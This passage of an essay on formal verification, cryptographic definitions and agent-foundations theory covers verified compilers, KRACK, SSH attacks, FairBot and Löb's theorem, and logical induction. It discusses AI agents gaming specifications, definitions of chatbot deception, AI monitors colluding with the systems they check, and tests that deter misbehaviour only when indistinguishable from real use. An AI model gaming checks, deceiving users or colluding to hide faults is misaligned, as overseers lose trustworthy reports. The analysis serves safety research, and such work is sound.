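Leroy's C compiler, CompCert, comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs that each had only one correct result, ran them through several compilers and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

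Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in CompCert that came from its unverified front end, the part that first reads the program. In one case, the compiled function evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two further bugs came from an incomplete formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the limit on a 16-bit field in an instruction, so CompCert produced numbers too large for the field, though the next program in the chain caught the error. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found no bugs in the verified middle part, where all the other compilers had some. This is particularly good evidence for verification because the testers were trying to break the compiler. Leroy responded to the findings by verifying more of the front end.

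### Fourier analysis in a privacy program

The proofs for seL4 and CompCert are huge but use little mathematics beyond logic. SampCert needed much more. It generates random noise for differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases t and t′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

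Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′) ∈ S].

Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation so that, if the parameter ε is small, the output hardly depends on whether a given person is in the data. This guarantee requires noise with the right distribution, and programs that approximated that distribution with floating-point numbers have leaked private information. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that generate the noise with exact arithmetic, verified in more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. Amazon Web Services uses the resulting code.

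One of their theorems concerns noise in which each whole number k has probability proportional to exp(−(k − μ)²/2σ²), where μ is the true count. It uses a slightly weaker definition of privacy that limits the Rényi divergence D_α, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose two databases have counts that differ by one. Writing θ(c) for the sum of exp(−(k − c)²/2σ²) over all whole numbers k, and completing the square, gives

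D_α = α/(2σ²) + log(θ(c)/θ(0))/(α − 1),

where α > 1 and c depends on α and is usually not a whole number. The privacy guarantee is that D_α ≤ α/(2σ²), so what remains to prove is θ(c) ≤ θ(0). The Poisson summation formula, a standard result of Fourier analysis, turns θ(c) into a sum of cosines:

θ(c) = σ√(2π) · Σₙ exp(−2π²σ²n²) cos(2πnc).

Every coefficient is positive and every cosine is at most 1, with equality at c = 0, which proves the inequality.

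De Medeiros and colleagues know of no simple proof that avoids this machinery. They could use it because Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained it. They also used the library's number theory and topology to handle infinite sums. In *Verified Collaboration*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2025), credits Mathlib with making SampCert possible. He also reports that the new program runs twice as fast as its predecessor, because Lean let the programmer optimise aggressively without fear of introducing bugs.

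This answers another part of the 1979 objection, that nobody would have a reason to use anyone else's verification. Mathlib has more than 750 contributors and 270,000 theorems, according to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026). People reuse and generalise its proofs much as mathematicians do on paper. SampCert is also a better example for funders than RSA in one respect, because its developers needed a theorem and found it already in a form they could use, whereas Fermat's theorem had no application for three centuries.

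### Failures outside the proof

Other verified systems have failed while their theorems remained true. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes that each run one service on several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none, although unverified systems often have protocol errors.

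Most of the bugs came from a false assumption about the environment in which the system ran. One server crashed when the operating system delivered only part of a client's request, because its developers had assumed that each request would arrive whole. Another system's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Two bugs in the verification tools could make an incorrect program pass as verified. One of the faulty specifications allowed the system to carry out the same request twice.

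The faulty code and specifications were usually only a few hundred lines long, so Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified parts. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Two components can also each be proved secure and still be insecure when combined. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure and, separately, the encryption that follows it. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced KRACK, an attack in which someone within radio range makes a device reinstall a key it is already using.

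Reinstalling the key resets a counter, but the encryption is secure only if no counter value repeats under the same key. Messages sent with the same key and counter value are masked with the same sequence of bits, so an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted messages to cancel the mask. The proof for the encryption assumed that the counter never repeats, but the proof for the handshake did not guarantee this. The vulnerability is "pretty straightforward", according to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptography blog post, yet it lasted for more than a decade after the standard appeared. Researchers later built a more detailed model that includes the attack and used it to prove that some of the patches prevent it.

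Verified systems can also leak information through the processor. Under seL4's confidentiality theorem, one program cannot learn another's secrets without authorisation. The theorem assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case," because the model leaves out timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, so one program can sometimes tell what another has been doing by measuring how long its own memory accesses take.

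This became a much bigger problem in January 2018, when researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache, and a program can read secrets from those traces. People had mostly reasoned about processors using the official description of what each instruction does, which omits these traces. Kocher's timing attack on RSA had exploited the same kind of omission 22 years earlier.

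### Verified code written by AI

Companies now use several methods to keep proofs consistent with the programs they run. Amazon's Cedar, a language for stating who may access what, has a formal model in Lean about a tenth the size of the program that customers use. De Moura reports that about 100 million random tests compare the two each night. Microsoft automatically translates the code of its main cryptographic library into Lean and reruns the proofs when engineers change the code. This partly answers the complaint that real software changes too fast to verify, at least for components whose purpose stays the same.

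AI systems have also made the proofs far cheaper to write. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design a consensus protocol, a set of rules that keeps copies of a database in agreement when computers fail or messages arrive late. They gave the agent an organised collection of published techniques, a skeleton of working code and a Lean library of definitions and reusable proofs. The agent designed the protocol, implemented it and proved its design safe in about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $198.69. On average, the protocol responded 12.2% faster than the best existing one when half the requests were writes, and 33.3% faster when most were reads. By formalising older protocols in Lean, agents also found four unreported safety flaws.

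Comparing the agent's $199 with seL4's 20 person-years would be misleading, because seL4's proof extends to the C code, while the agent's covers a model of the protocol. The $199 also leaves out the researchers' work on the library and the other tools.

The agent proved only safety, which here means that clients never receive inconsistent answers. A system that never answers is safe in this sense, just as Hoare's division program satisfies its triple when y = 0. When Burgelin and colleagues tried a general-purpose coding agent without their tools, several of its versions stopped serving clients even though most of the computers were still running. A safety proof would not have ruled out this failure. They conclude that human experts are still essential for steering the search and certifying its results.

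Cheap proofs make mistakes in the specification more dangerous. Take Hoare's specification for division, that the program should end with x = r + y × q and r < y, and assume y is positive. The program x := 0; q := 0; r := 0 satisfies it. This program always finishes, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it is correct, but it has destroyed the number it was supposed to divide. The specification doesn't require x to keep its original value. (Hoare did warn that his condition was necessary for correctness but not sufficient.)

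Few people asked to write a division program would do this, but an AI agent searching for anything the checker will accept might well. The agent in Krentsel and colleagues' database example did something similar when it regenerated the benchmark's data instead of storing it. Requiring x to end with its starting value closes the loophole, but someone has to notice the omission first.

De Millo and colleagues were right about this part of the problem. Maurer answered that a proof of correctness needs both a formal step, from the specification to the program, and an informal one, from what people want to the specification. Asperti and colleagues agree. AI systems have made the formal step take much less work. The informal step still requires people to read the specification and try it out, which is easier when the specification is short. seL4's abstract specification is about 4,900 lines of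 Isabelle, and its developers still test the verified kernel to check whether it behaves as they intended.

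## Questions to ask before trying to prove anything

The successes and failures in cryptography and software verification suggest five questions to ask about a proposed problem before working on it:

1. Is there a definition that people who care about the problem accept?
2. Does the theorem describe the system people will build, or can they design the system to match the theorem?
3. Can anyone check or enforce the hypotheses?
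4. Does the conclusion survive if the hypotheses hold only approximately?
5. Would the answer change a design, a test or a decision?

The order matters because a bad answer to one question often makes the later ones impossible to answer. For example, nobody can check a theorem's hypotheses if its central term is undefined.

### Definitions that people accept

Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 definition of secure encryption is the standard example of a good answer. They later won the Turing Award, and the blog post *Psst—It's The Definition* credits the award mostly to that definition rather than to a deep theorem. Rogaway (2004) recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that they also proved the definition equivalent to alternatives that looked very different. Such equivalences are good evidence that a definition captures a real idea, because an accident of wording would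 be unlikely to appear in several forms.

People can easily overlook that something needs defining. Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the receiver detect tampering. Engineers had wanted both for decades and assumed they could combine a scheme for one with a scheme for the other, but some ways of combining them don't work. Nobody defined the combined goal until 2000. Rogaway (2019) recounts in *An Obsession with Definitions* that the NSA released a scheme for it soon afterwards, which the agency described as the product of a year and a half's work. He broke the scheme in less than a day, and credits this to knowing the definition, which sets out what an attacker may do and what counts as success.

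It is a bad sign if rival definitions disagree about simple cases, or if only the person who proposed a definition uses it.

### Theorems about the right system

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. In 2002 Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved a variant of its encryption secure, and in 2009 Martin Albrecht and colleagues found an attack that worked on both the variant and the real protocol. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) traces the failure to the proof's model, in which encrypted messages always arrived whole, whereas an attacker on a real network can deliver them in pieces.

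Each SSH packet begins with its encrypted length. The attacker records an encrypted block from someone else's session and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block and treats its first four bytes as a length. If the length is plausible, the server waits for that many bytes before checking the packet. The attacker sends one byte at a time and counts how many the server takes before it reports an error. That count reveals the length, and from it the attacker can work out four bytes of the secret message.

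*Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) then proved a different mode of SSH secure in a model that includes these attackers and follows the actual software. Designers can also change the system. Some later modes send the message length unencrypted, so the server no longer acts on a secret number, but an eavesdropper can see where each message ends.

A bad answer is a model that omits something an attacker can clearly do, or an ideal agent that nobody knows how to approximate.

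### Hypotheses that fail, and by how much

The worst hypotheses are those that could fail without anyone noticing until after the damage. In cryptography, for example, a nonce is a number that must not repeat, but Rogaway writes that nonces get reused "with alarming regularity". The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi worked by making a counter repeat under the same key. Even without an attacker, a counter may go backwards if someone restores the computer from a backup.

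In response, cryptographers designed "misuse-resistant" schemes, in which a repeated nonce reveals only whether someone has encrypted the same message twice. The hypothesis is as likely to fail as before, but its failure does much less harm.

For AI systems it matters a great deal what "approximately" means. Suppose a system picks the plan with the highest score p, while people care about the true value u, and p is within ε of u for every plan. Let a be the plan the system picks and b the best plan. Then

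u(a) ≥ p(a) − ε ≥ p(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε,

so using the score instead of the true value costs at most 2ε.

This bound requires the score to be accurate everywhere. Suppose there are a million plans worth between 0 and 1, and the score is exactly right for all but one, which is worth 0 but scores 2. The average error is two millionths, but the system picks the worthless plan. This is a Goodhart problem, in which optimising a measure makes it a bad measure. As a reply in the comments on the essay *Why Agent Foundations?* puts it, "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation." A theorem that assumes a small average error on the training data gives no protection against a system that searches for the exceptions.

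### Results that change a decision

SSH software moved to the mode that Paterson and Watson analysed, and by early 2016 about 94% of servers running OpenSSH, a leading version, preferred it. Their proof did not prompt every switch, since Dropbear, another version, switched in November 2008, before the proof existed. But the proof gave people a reason to think the new mode was better than the old one.

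Cryptographers have also defined goals that hardly anyone needed. Rogaway and Bellare worked on entity authentication partly because the problem was popular. In entity authentication, two parties each confirm that they have just spoken to the other. Rogaway came to think this nearly pointless, because Alice can learn that Bob was there a moment ago and still not know who will send the next message. He concedes that knowing who was just there may be exactly what a smartcard needs. To avoid defining a goal that hardly anyone needs, a proposer should name someone who would act differently if the theorem were true, and say what that person would do.

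Impossibility theorems and counterexamples can be useful by stopping a bad plan. For example, some devices can't store a long message, so they have to encrypt it as it arrives, and no such device can be fully misuse-resistant. Suppose an attacker gets the device to encrypt two long messages with the same nonce, and the messages differ only in their last bit. The device must output the start of the ciphertext before it reads the last bit, so both ciphertexts begin with the same bit. Two random strings would agree there only half the time, so the attacker can distinguish the ciphertexts from random strings, which the definition of misuse resistance forbids. An engineer who knows this can drop either full misuse resistance or the requirement to encrypt messages as they arrive, instead of spending years trying to meet both.

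A counterexample can do the same for a single design, as Rogaway's attack did for the NSA's scheme. But a negative result is useful only if it applies to a plan someone has. For example, a theorem that no method can verify every program is no reason to abandon a method for verifying one particular program.

### "Nobody can read this message without the key"

Taken literally, this claim is false, because anyone might guess the key. Rogaway gives a precise version. The attacker submits messages of its choice and receives either their real encryptions or random strings of the same length, and it has to tell which. Its advantage is

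Pr[it answers "real" when they are real] − Pr[it answers "real" when they are random].

An advantage of 0.9 means the scheme is broken, while 2⁻⁴⁰ means the attacker has learned almost nothing. The security claim is then that every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has a tiny advantage. This claim allows the message's length to leak, which cryptographers accept.

The claim also does well on the question about the system, since computers can carry out encryption exactly, including the arithmetic in RSA. Engineers can block timing attacks like Kocher's by writing the program so that its running time doesn't depend on the key. But the usual model still ignores the power a device uses and the radiation it gives off.

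Three main hypotheses remain: the key is random and secret, the nonce never repeats, and the underlying cipher is hard to break. Engineers can largely enforce the first two, but the third is a hardness assumption, and the only evidence for it is that attacks have failed. A slightly non-random key does little harm. If every event's probability is within δ of what it would be with a perfectly random key, then so is the probability that the attacker answers "real", and the attacker's advantage rises by at most δ. To limit the damage from repeated nonces, the designer can choose a misuse-resistant scheme. The last question is easy to answer, since anyone who builds a browser has to choose an encryption scheme.

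### "This chatbot never deceives its user"

This claim fails the first question because deception has no agreed definition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, says that the concept "remains an open question". Its own definition doesn't require intent, only behaviour that creates false beliefs and serves the system's objectives. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) makes no assumption about the model's beliefs and counts failing to acknowledge uncertainty as deception. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), philosophers also disagree, and some reject the definition "to cause to believe what is false" because it includes honest mistakes.

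These differences affect even very simple cases. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program trades and hides it. A definition based only on outcomes counts those runs as deceit, though the program didn't hide the trade for the effect this would have on the user. A regulator protecting customers might want to count them, but a researcher looking for models that plot against their developers would not. I doubt one definition could serve both.

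A mathematician could simply pick a definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out one by Ward and colleagues, in which S deceives T about a proposition φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision or action,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe that φ is true.

This sensibly covers true but misleading statements and strategic omissions. But the claim now has trouble with the third question, because a proof would have to assume something about what the chatbot believes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats believing φ as acting as though φ were true, so we wouldn't have to look inside the model. That might work for an agent that trades shares, but if a chatbot only writes text, we have little evidence of its beliefs except its other statements.

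Asking the chatbot what it believed earlier doesn't settle the matter either. Shkolnikov considers a game in which a model is asked to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reveal it several turns later. If we repeat the game with all randomness switched off until the final answer, the model's state up to that point is identical in every game, yet its answers can differ. The number it reveals therefore need not be one it chose at the start. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution about using the word "deception" when experiments can't establish that a system privately has accurate beliefs.

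Narrower claims can pass these tests. Levine describes a hypothetical tool that takes some hypotheses and an inequality and returns either a formally checkable proof or "unknown". If a proof checker sits between the neural network and the user and replaces every rejected proof with "unknown", we can claim that the tool never presents a false inequality as proved. Mathematicians agree on what a formal proof is, and the guarantee needs no theory of the network. Engineers can enforce it by sending all output through the checker, and a second, independently written checker would reduce the risk from bugs in the first. With this guarantee, a mathematician can use the result without reading the proof.

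The tool might still mislead someone because, as Levine notes, it could correctly prove a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. For an ordinary chatbot, a comparable claim would be that every quotation it attributes to a document appears there word for word. A simple program can enforce this, although an accurate quotation can still mislead when taken out of context.

### Theory built before its definitions

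Someone applying the five questions would have rejected some very good work. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an algorithm that decides whether any statement of formal logic is universally valid. There was no accepted definition of an algorithm at the time. Alonzo Church proposed one to Kurt Gödel in the mid-1930s, and Gödel called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation using a simple machine that reads and writes symbols, and proved that no algorithm can do what Hilbert and Ackermann asked. Church had just proved the same result using his own definition, but Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common form of the resulting principle, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation.

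A funder applying the first question strictly in 1935 would have turned Turing down. Yet his theorem easily passes the last question, because it gave mathematicians a reason to stop looking for a general algorithm. If Turing had found one, he could have just shown it to people, but he had to define what counts as an algorithm to prove that none existed.

Many mathematicians consider finding the right questions and concepts the most important part of their subject. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the important parts of modern research involve working out what the question is and developing a framework for answering it. Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton a new way to describe how they change. Some alignment researchers think their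 field is still looking for ideas of this kind. *Why Agent Foundations?* describes people who expect no substantial progress until someone answers questions such as what it means for part of the world to optimise. In the essay *Agent foundations*, a researcher says this work fits neither the usual model of mathematics nor that of science.

Early definitions also tend to contain mistakes. Rogaway found errors in his own, and argues that such errors only slightly reduce the value of a good definition. He thinks people can best judge a definition in retrospect, by how many others use it and whether they say interesting things with it. If he is right, people who require an accepted definition at the start are asking for evidence that can't exist yet.

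People can build on a bad definition before anyone notices its faults. In 2012 Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks defined a form of authenticated encryption that was supposed to encrypt messages as they arrive and tolerate repeated nonces. Two years later, a dozen entrants in a cryptographic competition claimed to meet the definition. But each block of ciphertext depends only on the text up to that point, so an attacker who can put chosen text in front of a secret, and have both encrypted repeatedly with the same nonce, can recover the secret one byte at a time. The attacker arranges for a block to contain one unknown byte, tries all 256 values, and moves on to the next byte. This takes about 4,100 attempts for a 16-byte secret, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Rogaway allows that every scheme of this type may have this weakness, but he thought the definition had worse faults, including that it effectively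 prevented the receiver from decrypting messages as they arrive. A scheme could therefore provably meet the definition and still not give users what they needed.

*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) describes the same risk when AI systems translate whole theories into computer-checkable form. A bad definition can go unnoticed through several layers of results, and fixing it means reworking everything built on it. The Turing and RSA examples were also chosen because they ended well.

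A funder can support both kinds of work by judging them differently. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency starts with a broad "opportunity space", which Dalrymple (2023) sets out for this field in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The space should be important if true, under-explored relative to its potential, and ready for new people or resources, none of which requires a settled definition. More focused programmes then emerge from it, and the five questions suit those programmes much better.

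For exploratory work, a funder could ask for test cases instead of an accepted definition. Turing could have supplied some, because everyone in 1935 agreed that long division was an algorithm. Someone who wants to define deception could say in advance whether the coin-tossing program, an honest mistake and a misleading true statement should count. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* suggests another quick check, which is to derive a few basic properties from a proposed definition before building a theory on it. The first grant could be small and fixed-term, and renewal could depend partly on whether anyone outside the original group has found a use for the definition.

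## Programs that reason about other programs and themselves

Agent foundations is the part of alignment research closest to pure mathematics. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The field's best-known theorems concern programs that prove things about other programs or themselves.

### Cooperation by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

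This changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s game theorists described a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. The best reply to CliqueBot is another CliqueBot. But if someone adds a comment to the code of one copy, the two defect against each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express facts about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

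When FairBot plays another FairBot, the two programs cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. This is surprising because each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, which suggests that both will fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of the question of whether the programs cooperate. Every one of them gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

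□φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "PA has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove □φ → φ for every φ, even though the implication only means that φ is true if PA proves it. For example, when φ is "0 = 1", PA can prove the implication only if it also proves that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ, and reason inside PA:

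1. Suppose □ψ. Since ψ implies □ψ → φ, and PA can prove that it does, we get □(□ψ → φ).
2. If PA has a proof of ψ, then PA can check that proof, so we also get □□ψ.
3. Combining the two gives □φ, and by assumption this gives φ.
4. We have now proved □ψ → φ without any supposition. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ.
5. Since PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

For the two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". From the source code, PA can prove □A → B and □B → A. If PA has a proof of "A and B", it has a proof of each, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both searches succeed and the FairBots cooperate.

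Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different languages, and some cooperate even if they use different axioms. But the outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. CupodBot cooperates *unless* it proves that its opponent will defect, and the same argument shows that two CupodBots defect against each other.

The outcome of a match between FairBot and CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns FairBot into CupodBot. In a suitably symmetric proof system, the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

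FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X somebody can write another that cooperates with every program except X.

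### How long the proofs must be

FairBot might search forever, so it can't be used as it stands. Critch's FairBotₖ searches only proofs of at most k characters. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the limit k. In Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, if the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Applying this to the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy" shows that two copies cooperate when k is large enough.

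The difficulty lies in step 2 of Löb's argument. A proof that a proof exists is usually longer than the original, and the argument works only if both fit within the limit. Critch expected the length to grow roughly in proportion. (An AI system later found a gap in his published proof, and he corrected the theorem's hypothesis.)

Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem in Lean for one particular proof system. The best bound they could prove on the length of the longer proof was a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the shorter one. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with k. Proving the bound took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote.

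The theorem shows that a threshold for k exists, but nobody knows how large it is, and Levine lists estimating it as an open problem. The question is how many symbols the shortest proof of P needs, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how much proof search to allow.

An exhaustive search for proofs takes a lot of compute, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. A designer could replace the exhaustive search with an AI prover. Opponents still couldn't exploit the program as long as a proof checker verified every proof it acted on. But the prover might miss a proof that exists, and then the theorem would no longer guarantee cooperation.

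Other matches depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. Suppose FairBotₖ plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. That search fails, so the program cooperates with FairBotₖ. But FairBotₖ can establish this only by finding a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the open question in logic of whether a system can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length n. Because this question is open, 9 of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs remain undecided.

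### Simulating the opponent

If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give this as a reason to study programs that simulate their opponents rather than prove things about them. Oesterheld had earlier proposed a version of FairBot that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does.

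When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but one of them eventually cooperates outright with probability 1. Every program further up the chain then cooperates too. With ε = 0.01, the chain has 99 nested simulations on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 points one time in a hundred and 1 point otherwise, averaging 1.02 instead of the 2 it could get by cooperating.

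The method fails with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts almost two new simulations on average, each of those starts almost two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that their programs can then sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself if all the others worked against it. Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot sustain some of these payoffs.

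Simulation also works only if the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues similarly point out that testing an AI system deters bad behaviour only in situations the system can't distinguish from the test.

### Applying program games to AI agents

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models played repeated games by submitting Python programs, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next one. Only the models instructed to deceive wrote programs that used feints, and they didn't score much better than their opponents. The programs parsed each other's code instead of proving theorems about it, so the experiment is weak evidence about FairBot, but it suggests that AI agents could use code to make commitments to each other.

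Cooperation between AI systems may be undesirable for safety. If developers have two systems check each other's work, both may do better by not reporting each other's faults. Duclaux and colleagues model such collusion as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma and ask how much the systems need to know about each other to sustain it.

They prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes, then reading code makes no difference to the possible equilibria. The result covers equilibria in which players don't choose their programs at random. A player could switch to its best action without changing what its opponent does, so in equilibrium it must already be taking that action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players therefore defect, which here means that each system reports the other.

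They also simulated intermediate cases with eight small programs. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. At one setting, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold probably applies only to this set of programs, and nobody has shown that large neural networks behave the same way.

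Still, this is the clearest case I know of where program games could change a design, because a developer might limit what an AI monitor and the system it monitors can learn about each other. That would be hard if both are copies of the same model.

### Why an agent can't prove itself trustworthy

Löb's theorem can also make a program behave badly. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, you will defect", and defects if it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this seemingly sensible precaution makes DIMCID defect against everyone if its search limit is large enough. In 2022, Critch and two colleagues had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If there were a proof of "if I cooperate, you will defect", DIMCID would defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, and an implication with a false premise is true. The implication is therefore true if it is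 provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

An agent that wants to build a successor or rewrite itself faces a similar problem. Suppose the agent reasons in a theory T and will only build a successor that it can prove safe. The successor also reasons in T, and takes an action whenever it proves φ, the statement that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the first agent has to prove □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true) for every action the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that T already proves safe. If an action is unsafe, T can't prove the implication without also proving φ, which is false. The agent therefore can't approve the successor in advance, even though the successor's reasoning is as good as its own.

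LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this inability to trust the Löbian obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who set out the problem in 2013, considered letting the successor use a weaker theory that T can prove sound, but then every generation has to reason in a weaker theory than the last.

The obstacle applies to agents that demand a proof before every change to their own reasoning, and I don't know of anyone who has built such an agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. Developers of language models don't face the obstacle either, since they approve new models on the basis of tests.

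### Betting on mathematics

An agent that can't prove a statement in time still has to judge how likely it is to be true. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it gives every provable statement probability 1 from the start, however long the proof. *Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who don't yet know all the consequences of their axioms.

This approach treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If the price on day n is 60 cents, the reasoner assigns φ a 60% probability and will buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow, separate process keeps publishing new theorems.

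Suppose the reasoner prices φ and "not φ" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will owe exactly $1 whichever is true, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents. If the prices never improve, the trader can repeat this every day.

A subtler trader might exploit a pattern in the market's prices. Suppose the market lists a new distant digit of π each day and always prices "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents. If about one digit in ten is a 7, as in the digits computed so far, then a trader that sells a thousand of these shares collects $300 and pays out about $100. It can limit its possible losses by selling a few shares at a time and waiting for someone to compute the digits before selling more.

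On each day, a trader's holdings have a range of possible values, given the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable market that cannot be exploited by any trader that chooses its trades in polynomial time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, present this single criterion and list properties that follow from it.

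In the limit, the price of every provable sentence goes to $1, the price of every refutable sentence goes to $0, and the prices together form a consistent set of probabilities. The prices also reflect patterns long before the theorems that confirm them are published. If no polynomial-time trader can predict which digits of π are 7, the price of a claim that a digit not yet computed is 7 settles near 10 cents. Logical inductors also have a strong form of trust in their own reasoning, which a theory like PA can't achieve by proof.

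*Logical Induction* also proves that logical inductors exist. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The paper's algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has almost nothing to gain.

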